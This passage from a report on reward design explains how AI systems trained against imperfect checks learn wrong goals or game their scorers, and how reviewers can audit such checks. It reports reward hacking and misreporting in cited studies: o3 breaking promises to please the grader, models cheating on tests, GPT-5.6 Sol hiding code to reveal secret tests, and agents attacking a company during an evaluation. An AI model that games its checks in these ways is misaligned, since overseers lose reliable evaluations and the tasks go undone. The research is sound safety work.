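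Wang and colleagues found the same correlation, 0.90, for the product of collisions, drivable-area compliance and progress as for the sum of drivable-area compliance and progress. The study therefore does not support multiplying in particular. The choice of items seems to matter more than the gate for ranking these planners, which all pass the gates in most scenes.

Eight planners is also a small sample, and a planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points from run to run. The main limitation is that the study compares planners with different designs, so a correlation across them does not establish that one planner will drive better after its developers train it to raise the score.

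### What happens when planners train on the score

The human driver scores 94.8 on the standard test set, with perfect marks for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. These marks are high partly because Dauner and colleagues removed frames in which the human scored badly. A planner can therefore beat the human by a noticeable margin only by travelling further in the four seconds.

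Vault's training rewards this. The planner generates many paths, stores those that get a perfect NAVSIM score, and learns to imitate both them and the human's path. Some of the stored paths overtake a car that the human driver stayed behind. Xing and colleagues found that training on the stored paths raised progress from 91.8 to 92.9 and the collision item from 98.7 to 99.0, while comfort fell from 99.9 to 99.0. The overall score rose from 93.9 to 94.6.

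A yes-or-no gate also gives no credit for a margin of safety, so a car just inside the edge of the road scores as well as one in the middle of its lane. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FlowR2A* that high-scoring paths tend to lie close to the limits of the safety checks. Their planner generates paths to match a requested score. At first, requesting a higher score made its overall results worse because it produced paths that crossed those limits. To help prevent this, they replaced the yes-or-no labels for time to collision and drivable area with readings for each moment of the path.

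Zhu and colleagues looked for changes in driving that the score misses. They compared versions of other groups' released planners from before and after optimisation. The table shows four planners that first learned to imitate human driving and were then trained by reinforcement learning on the NAVSIM score or a close variant. "Wobble", measured in radians, is the total change in how sharply the planned path turns from one half-second to the next.

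| Planner | NAVSIM score (version 1) | Driving in the right direction | Wobble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Version 1 records whether the car drives in the right direction but leaves the result out of the score. To confirm that this omission matters, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that differed only in that one path went the wrong way, for an average of 8.8 metres. The scores within a pair differed by 0.00002 on average. Training therefore did not directly discourage the decline in both ReCogDrive models. The small drop for Qwen-Drive could be chance.

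The score does not capture most of the wobble for a different reason. NAVSIM scores the simulated car's motion, and the car's controller smooths out a wobbly plan. The comfort limits are also so loose that planners failed them in only 0.14 per cent of cases. The researchers removed 70 to 74 per cent of the wobble from DiffusionDriveV2's paths by smoothing them, but the average score changed by less than 0.01.

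Training improved results on the gated conditions, but not equally everywhere. On the original scenes of version 2's hard set, ReCogDrive-2B's drivable-area compliance rose from 0.827 to 0.907, but on the shifted and rotated scenes it rose only from 0.721 to 0.726. NoRD improved substantially on both, from 0.651 to 0.836 on the original scenes and from 0.593 to 0.713 on the shifted and rotated ones. NoRD's higher progress score on the standard test set came almost entirely from passing the gates more often, since its plans became slower and shorter.

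Zhu and colleagues then had the planners replan every half-second in 288 difficult scenes, using two ways of moving the car. In one, a controller steered a simulated car along the plan, as NAVSIM does. In the other, called playback, the simulator put the car exactly at each planned position. The table includes TOAD, which searches for a high-scoring path while driving instead of retraining its planner.

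| Planner | Score with a controller | Score with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |
| TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | 0.761 → 0.854 |

With a controller, optimisation helped all five planners, but with playback it made three of them much worse. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of times Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback.

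Repeated planning seems essential to this reversal. When Zhu and colleagues made the trained Qwen-Drive keep its first plan for the full four seconds, switching between controller and playback changed its score by only 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 per cent of its plans included slowing down after the first half-second. But each new plan tended to start at a higher speed than the previous plan had set for that moment, so replanning kept delaying the slowdown.

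A real car has a controller and cannot jump to a planned position, so the controller results are probably closer to normal driving. But the playback results show that much of the improvement depended on how the simulator carried out the plans. Zhu and colleagues have not established which part of the controller's smoothing made the difference.

It is also unclear why NoRD and TOAD kept their gains. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of paths based on human driving, and TOAD's search penalises moving away from its starting path, so both are somewhat limited in how far they can go to raise the score. But Qwen-Drive's training also rewarded staying close to the human's path, and its score with playback fell the most.

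## From reward to behaviour: what the trained system learns

Suppose the grocery chain has chosen the right condition, its sensor never errs, no risky route gets more reward than a safe one, and the robot has not learned a way round the check. Every training trip then gets the right score. The robot may still hit people once it is deployed, because a reward affects behaviour only through training.

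When training ends, the chain copies the finished policy onto its delivery robots. Each robot then uses the policy to turn camera images into movements, usually without anything computing a reward. A robot heading for a child outside a school therefore loses no reward by driving on. Whether it brakes depends on how zero rewards during training, on other streets, shaped its policy.

Computing the reward during deployment and showing it to the robot would not be enough to stop the robot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that was trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. It gained reward for each correct visit, lost reward for each wrong one, and received its past rewards as part of its input. In training, another bot often led the way in the correct order. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in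 a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, doing far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent could see the penalties, but it had learned to follow the bot rather than respond to them.

Some systems, such as the driving planner TOAD, do use a score while they operate, so a zero can rule out a path immediately. Other systems keep learning during use, but they have to commit violations before they can learn from them. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. It got good at chopping before it learned to leave any trees standing, so it usually cleared the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time. In a version where an empty forest could not regrow, the loss was permanent.

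### A gate that never closes

Suppose the chain trains its robot on wide suburban pavements where nobody is ever in the way. Two possible policies take the shortest path, but only one of them stops for people.

| Place | Stops for people | Never stops |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb, in training | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Market street, in use | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 | 0 × 0.9 = 0 |

The gated reward would rank the two policies correctly in the market street, but training never applies it there. In the suburb the gate is always 1, so G × T equals T, and the robot learns what it would have learned without the gate. The chain would see a training record with no violations whether the robot respected the condition or had never met a reason to break it.

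A few crowded trips would make the reward favour stopping, though only slightly. If one trip in 1,000 goes through a crowd, the policy that stops earns an average reward of 0.8998, and the one that does not stop earns 0.8991. There is also a 37 per cent chance that a training run of 1,000 trips includes no crowd.

When two policies earn the same reward, training often produces the one that is easier for the system to learn, and never stopping is probably easier to learn than recognising people.

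### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this failure with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

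The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout training, but it had been the same for "get the coin" and "run to the right" because the agent couldn't do one without the other in those levels.

The success rate alone would not have shown this, because a character running right often hits the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that this small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind it.

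Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or simply to the right. They made the wall passable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The agent had a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. The two components had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

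Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. That is encouraging for a designer who knows what to vary, but the amount of variation needed differs from task to task. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the researchers gradually widened the area around the corner where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

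An agent can learn a misleading goal that only partly matches the reward in training. In a third game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys was a good strategy. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it could use only half the keys.

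### Skill in the service of the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation to exclude ordinary breakdowns. In the new situation, the system must still be capable of pursuing the intended goal, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. The system need not represent any goal internally. When the researchers turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation. Getting stuck also did less damage, since an agent that does nothing in that task scores about zero, while the one that skilfully followed the wrong bot scored well below zero.

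Greater skill can therefore make a system more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates how good those results are. If the estimates are biased, better predictions make the system more effective at reaching the wrong outcomes. A delivery robot that never stops for people does more harm if its engineers make it faster.

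A system can also bring about the new situation by succeeding. Shah and colleagues put an agent in a grid where it gained 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points, but a shielded agent destroyed any monster that hit it. In training runs of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present, so agents did well by collecting shields. In test runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting more apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced grids without monsters and did not make this mistake.

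Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps training included so few harmful questions that always giving an informative answer earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. But OpenAI had told the people rating answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred the advice. In that case the reward was wrong, and the model had learned it correctly. The two explanations call for different fixes, and the answer alone does not show which is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both faults can occur in the same system.

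These experiments show that a system trained with a correct reward can learn a wrong goal, but they don't show how often this happens. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure.

### Do trained systems pursue reward itself?

A system could learn to do whatever it believes will score well, a goal that fits every training example regardless of what the designer rewards. With a gated reward, such a system would meet the condition wherever it expected a check, but would have no reason to meet it elsewhere.

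Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not usually produce reward optimisers. Turner defines these as agents that reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Turner's main argument is that reward is a number the training procedure uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the robot's ability to recognise rubbish, pick it up and bin it. If the robot later works out that the button changes its behaviour, training has still never reinforced seeking the button. A robot that already steers towards tidy rooms would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of tidying.

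Turner argues that training selects for anything that always goes with reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If a robot gets its reward only on reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and reaching red things. Turner adds that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that care mainly about that. Some learning methods have been proved to end up with the reward-maximising policy, but only under conditions that Turner says don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

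Turner limits the argument to certain training methods and says that starting from a pretrained language model changes the situation in ways the essay does not analyse. This gap is important because the rubbish robot learns about its button late, after other habits have formed, whereas a language model has been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Reasoning about the grader can therefore be present from the first step, and training can strengthen it whenever it raises the reward.

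Other writers give reasons to expect reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls it a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and leads to high-scoring behaviour without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, add that working out what the grader rewards scores well in many environments, so more training should make models more likely to find this strategy. Turner accepts that a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, but argues that the same training strengthens the rewarded activities just as much.

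Good results in training can't show which motivation a system has learned. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) observes that the rival predictions have the same justification, because each proposed motivation would lead to behaviour that scores well. Redwood Research uses "motivation" here only to predict what a system will do, and makes no claim about its inner workings. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motivations that look identical in training can have radically different results in use. To tell them apart, a researcher has to find or create a situation in which they lead to different actions.

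### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created such a situation by changing a model's beliefs. They had a language model write thousands of documents, including news articles and internal memos, about a fictional world where OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. In both cases, a model that serves its users should follow the users' preferred style, while a model that seeks reward should follow the grader's.

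The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. A model that learned only that graders like a certain style might adopt it because it inferred that users like it too. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right target for each model.

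They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's style as training went on. Its preferences between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, which involved honesty, the model could complete its task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The documents stated that the grader rewarded either honesty or finishing the task, and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the other.

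| Saved version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version sided with the grader against the leadership in both directions. A gate on honesty would have appeared to work with this model, which kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

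The increase from the early version to the late one is less certain than the result for the late version. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested and to versions that OpenAI had not yet given safety training. More capable models may recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

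This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader can control what a trained model does, which the rubbish-robot story would not predict. It does not refute Turner's claim, which is about valuing reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further modification. A direct test would let models choose between getting the reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting the reward, in many settings where the reward brings no other advantage.

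### What a faulty check teaches

The discussion so far has assumed that the reward is correct. If the check is flawed, a model that exploits the flaw may learn more than that particular trick. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others as evidence that training on open reward hacking also makes models misbehave on unrelated prompts. One remedy, called inoculation prompting, rewrites the training instructions to permit what the reward encourages, so the model doesn't learn that defying its instructions is rewarded. Højmark and colleagues say this remedy is partial and can still leave undesirable behaviour.

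Højmark and colleagues also found that teaching a model to cheat on tests made it more responsive to graders. In their experiments on coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86 points.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether changing a model's beliefs could stop the misbehaviour from spreading. It trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model could get the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. A control group was trained on the same problems without these loopholes. Some models were first trained on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment in models that learned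 to hack.

Teaching a model the right rule beforehand doesn't reliably protect it either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution of five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating on other tasks, whose tests contradict the instructions so that a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these, the same programming training raised the cheating rate of the original gpt-oss-20b, without the constitution, from 3 to 38 per cent. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it did not reduce the cheating.

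Some effects of the earlier training lasted. On short written tasks unlike the programming ones, the models with the constitution still cheated less than the original model. The faulty reward most clearly affected tasks like those it had scored.

In a second experiment, which produced an even sharper boundary, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised answers to the same requests in plain language. Within 60 training steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests rose from 8 to 82 per cent, while its rate on plain requests barely changed. The models with the constitution learned more slowly but ended up at about the same rate. They could still cite their rules while breaking them, but in 92 per cent of their harmful answers they first reasoned that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per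 cent for the original model. One of them, for example, decided that a shiv was "just a small weapon".

A model may also learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model could learn it from example solutions when as few as 1 per cent of them contained hacks. Reinforcement learning then made the hacking more common and spread it to other kinds of task.

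### Systems that aim at the scorer

METR (2026) found this kind of behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

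The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also warns that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate is not a fixed property of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

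METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. But METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model misbehaved less, since that model might have learned either to behave well or to avoid detection. METR says a pre-release test cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

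OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) concluded that they seemed to do so mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them.

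Neither METR report compares a multiplied reward with an added one, or traces the behaviour to a particular reward formula, so these cases provide little evidence about which kind of reward is safer. Both do describe systems that worked on passing the check instead of doing the task. Multiplying would not by itself discourage that, since fooling the scorer also keeps the reward from being multiplied by zero.

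## Checking a gate before and during training

A reviewer can test a proposed gate in five steps, three before training and two during it. Each step can produce a result that should stop the run.

### Writing examples that fool the check

The reviewer begins with examples where the signal doesn't match the condition. For the grocery robot's bump sensor, one false pass would be a wheel running over someone's foot without triggering the sensor, and one false block would be a jolt on cobbles that triggers it. The reviewer should write down the right verdict for each example before running the check, so that the check's result can't influence their judgement.

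Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, checked software that marks arithmetic answers. A deliberately faulty version took the first number in an answer as the result, and it accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, and reading numbers more strictly cut it to zero. This last result covers only the kinds of wrong answer that Ray generated.

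A check may also accept none of the bad examples because it cannot read them. Ray gave 80 faulty software commands to an existing checking program, which accepted none of them. But the program could not parse any of them, so it might also have rejected correct commands in the same format. The reviewer therefore needs to test the check on good outputs as well as bad ones, in as many valid forms as possible. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer.

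Language models can help with the search. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes an answer that does the task badly but still earns full marks on a list of criteria. A separate judge must confirm that the defect is real and serious. Another model then rewrites the criteria, and the new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer loses marks and a review finds the other valid criteria intact. In one example, the criteria asked only for the capital of France, so an answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

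The separate confirmation matters because an attacker may solve the task by accident. When Rajan asked a model for wrong patches without showing it the correct fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed the tests were the correct fix.

Training should not start while the reviewer knows of a false pass that the system could plausibly produce and that scores as high as honest work. It should also wait if the check blocks a whole class of good outputs, such as every trip over cobbles.

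### How often the worse output scores higher

Much of training compares outputs, so an error does the most damage when it changes their ranking. Selection error is the probability that the check scores the worse of two outputs higher, counting a tie as half an error.

Take a yes-or-no check that passes a share f of violations and blocks a share b of good outputs, and give it pairs with one of each. It gets a pair wrong if it passes the violation and blocks the good output, and it produces a tie if it passes both or blocks both. If the two errors are independent,

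selection error = f × b + ½ × [f × (1 − b) + (1 − f) × b] = (f + b) / 2

A check that passes 5 per cent of violations and blocks 1 per cent of good outputs has a selection error of 3 per cent. If the selection error is 50 per cent, the check is no better than chance.

The reviewer should repeat the measurement on the whole reward, because the task score breaks ties between outputs that both pass. If violations always have the higher task score, every violation that wrongly passes scores higher than the good output. The selection error is then f + (1 − f) × b/2, or 5.5 per cent for the same check.

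Arunkumar and colleagues measured selection error in their experiment with access rules, where a language model explains a decision by citing features of the case. The true score, which they call faithfulness, is

2 × P × R / (P + R)

minus penalties for excessive length or the wrong decision. P is the share of cited features that matter to the decision. R is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers. A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision by itself and would no longer do so if any were missing. An explanation that cites all three relevant features and five irrelevant ones has P = 0.375 and R = 1, so it scores 0.55.

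They compared this exact score with seven degraded versions:

- "outcome only" looks just at whether the explanation states the right decision;
- "sufficiency" measures how far the cited features settle the decision;
- "recall only" uses R and ignores P;
- "noise" randomly misreads which features the explanation cites;
- "coarse categories" treats some related features as the same;
- "outdated rules" leaves out one access rule;
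- "model judge" has a language model identify the cited features.

For each of 60 cases, a program wrote explanations of known quality, which cited exactly the right features, half of the right features, every feature, or only irrelevant ones. The sufficiency check had a selection error of 0.208, compared with 0.504 for the outcome-only check. The sufficiency check still made errors because citing every feature always settles the decision.

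In this experiment, checks with a selection error below about 0.1 did little or no harm in training, and those near 0.2 or above did clear harm. No level of selection error is safe in general, but a reviewer could use 0.1 as a provisional limit until there is evidence from the task at hand.

Selection error can also show whether a repair worked. Yang and colleagues report the share of answer pairs in which the better answer scores higher, which is 100 per cent minus the selection error. Across nine sets of pairs, their method reduced the average selection error from 29.9 to 22.9 per cent.

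### Generous errors and strict errors

Selection error counts false passes and false blocks alike, so the reviewer also records which way the errors go. Arunkumar and colleagues average the check's score minus the true score, and call the check optimistic if the result is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. For a yes-or-no gate, reporting the two error rates separately is safer. A check that passes 10 violations and blocks 98 good outputs in 10,000 has an average error of −0.0088, which counts as pessimistic even though training could still exploit the 10 false passes.

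Whether a check produces more false passes or more false blocks often depends on the type of check. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the two error rates separately. Gupta and Joshi report that their rule-based maths checker wrongly rejected 10.4 per cent of answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model doing the same job had a false-pass rate of 33.6 per cent and a false-block rate of 16.2 per cent.

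Studies disagree about which error does more damage. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added random errors at a rate of 10 per cent. False passes lowered a small model's average score from 48.4 to 46.8, while false blocks lowered it only to 47.8. But Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics by Mitsuhashi and others in which random false blocks did more damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found that random errors at rates up to 20 per cent lowered scores on programming tasks by about 1 percentage point or less, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses.

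Part of the disagreement may come from how often the model is right. If the model answers 20 per cent of questions correctly, a gate with a 10 per cent false-pass rate and a 10 per cent false-block rate will pass 8 wrong answers and block 2 correct ones in every 100 answers. If the model answers 80 per cent correctly, the same gate will pass 2 wrong answers and block 8 correct ones.

Whether the system can learn to cause the error seems to matter more than either rate. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic using an exact checker with specific faults added. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation program output containing an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi give the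 final success rates as 0.6 per cent with this fault and 85.6 per cent without it. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less harm, leaving the success rate at 64.3 per cent, because the model mostly added the word to valid reasoning.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common a trigger is at the start and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. When those answers are worse than average, a common trigger leads to collapse, while a rare one tends to fade. When they are better than average, progress usually stalls, even if the trigger is rare at first.

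False passes can be fairly harmless if the system does not learn to produce them more often. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained the same small model on 250 programming tasks with two sets of tests, one of which let more wrong programs through. They report that the leakier tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed performance on separate tests by only 0.20.

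These results also show that a lower selection error does not always mean a better model. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the right one, and training stalled. When the checker accepted errors on only one side, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, so the selection error would have been lower. But the model ended up worse, probably because the reward now pushed it steadily in one direction.

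The reviewer should sample several thousand outputs from the untrained system and look for patterns that satisfy the gate. If a pattern is already common and the outputs containing it are worse than average, training should not start until someone has fixed the gate.

### Training with a second score in view

The fourth step is a trial run with a second measure of quality that is not used in the reward, like the physicians' criteria in the medical study. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each check and recorded the exact score throughout. The model's true score started at 0.731.

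The table gives selection errors from a second audit, which used the same family of access rules as training. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

| Check used as the reward | Selection error | Average error | True score after training | Steps with no learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
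| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% per feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% per feature | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 |
| Noise, 30% per feature | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

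The results fall into four patterns. With the sufficiency and recall-only checks, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first sufficiency run, on cases outside the training set, the check's score reached 0.940 while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations did not get longer, so a length limit would not have caught the padding.

The model learned little with the outcome-only check, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision and earned full marks, so most steps had no differences in reward to learn from. Heavy noise weakened learning because much of the training used misread explanations. Coarse categories, outdated rules and the model judge did little or no harm, because they mostly kept explanations in the right order even when the scores were wrong.

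A reviewer should stop the run if the second score falls while the reward rises, or if most steps provide no learning signal. The second score must be measured on enough cases to detect a fall. Arunkumar and colleagues used 96 cases for their final figures, which gave a standard error of about 0.02. Their checks during training used only eight cases, which would give a standard error of about 0.07, so one check could easily miss a fall of 0.064.

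A single trial can also miss the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a model judge in which five of ten training runs collapsed. At that rate, one trial has a 50 per cent chance of avoiding collapse, and three trials have a 12.5 per cent chance of all avoiding it.

Arunkumar and colleagues also estimate how much true score a faulty check costs, compared with training on the exact score:

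loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

In the paper's data, β is 1.81 for generous checks and 0.77 for strict ones, so generous errors cause 2.3 times as much loss for the same selection error and share of useful steps. But total losses were almost the same for the sufficiency check (0.204 and 0.232) and 15 per cent noise (0.193 and 0.223), and so were selection errors. β differs because the sufficiency check gave a learning signal on only about half the steps.

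The repeat runs support the difference more clearly. The researchers rewrote the training software and tried eight further configurations with two models of about 4 billion parameters. In one matched pair of runs, the sufficiency check reduced performance by 0.083 and 0.093, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 for 15 per cent noise. The four patterns reappeared, and the sufficiency check reduced performance in all ten repeat runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

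The size of the damage did not replicate. The damage from sufficiency was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeat runs, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, but none explained the difference. Starved runs were also unpredictable, as the damage from the outcome-only check was 0.019 in one repeat run and 0.094 in another that differed only in its random seed.

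The largest model in the study had about 4 billion parameters, because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on the available hardware. All the measurable damage came from one family of artificial access rules. On 14 real access policies, the untrained model already did well enough that most training steps provided little or no signal, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer can spot a dangerous check in advance, but its formula can't predict how much harm that check will do elsewhere.

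The second score can also fail to reveal problems. When the researchers tested their models on five of the real policies, the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, although the differences were within the margin of error. It cited nearly every feature, which raised R enough to make up for a low P. Looking at P and R separately would have revealed the padding.

### Auditing what the gate accepts

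The last step is to audit accepted outputs throughout training, since the training record can't show which of them are false passes. If a share p of accepted outputs are false passes, the chance that n random checks find none is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For p = 1 per cent and n = 300, this probability is 4.9 per cent. Finding no false pass in 300 random checks therefore supports an upper bound on p of about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. A bound of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 clean checks. The bound after n clean checks is close to 3/n.

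Finding a few false passes raises the bound.

| False passes found | Upper bound after 300 checks | Upper bound after 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

The reviewer should choose the highest tolerable false-pass rate before the audit and stop the run if the bound exceeds it. Two false passes that use the same trick are also a reason to stop, because training may be making the trick more common. The table applies only to outputs chosen at random, not to an audit that starts with the highest-scoring ones.

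The calculation also assumes that the auditor is always right. If the auditor misses half of all false passes, 300 clean checks support a bound of only 2 per cent. Auditor error can matter a lot, as Rajan's estimate that 6.9 per cent of accepted patches were wrong shows. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.7 per cent. A second model agreed that 56 of the 60 patches counted as wrong were wrong, and it rejected 32 others. The estimate is therefore 6.4 per cent if a patch counts as wrong only when both models reject it, and 10.5 per cent if one rejection is enough. The choice of whose verdicts to count made at least as much difference as sampling error.

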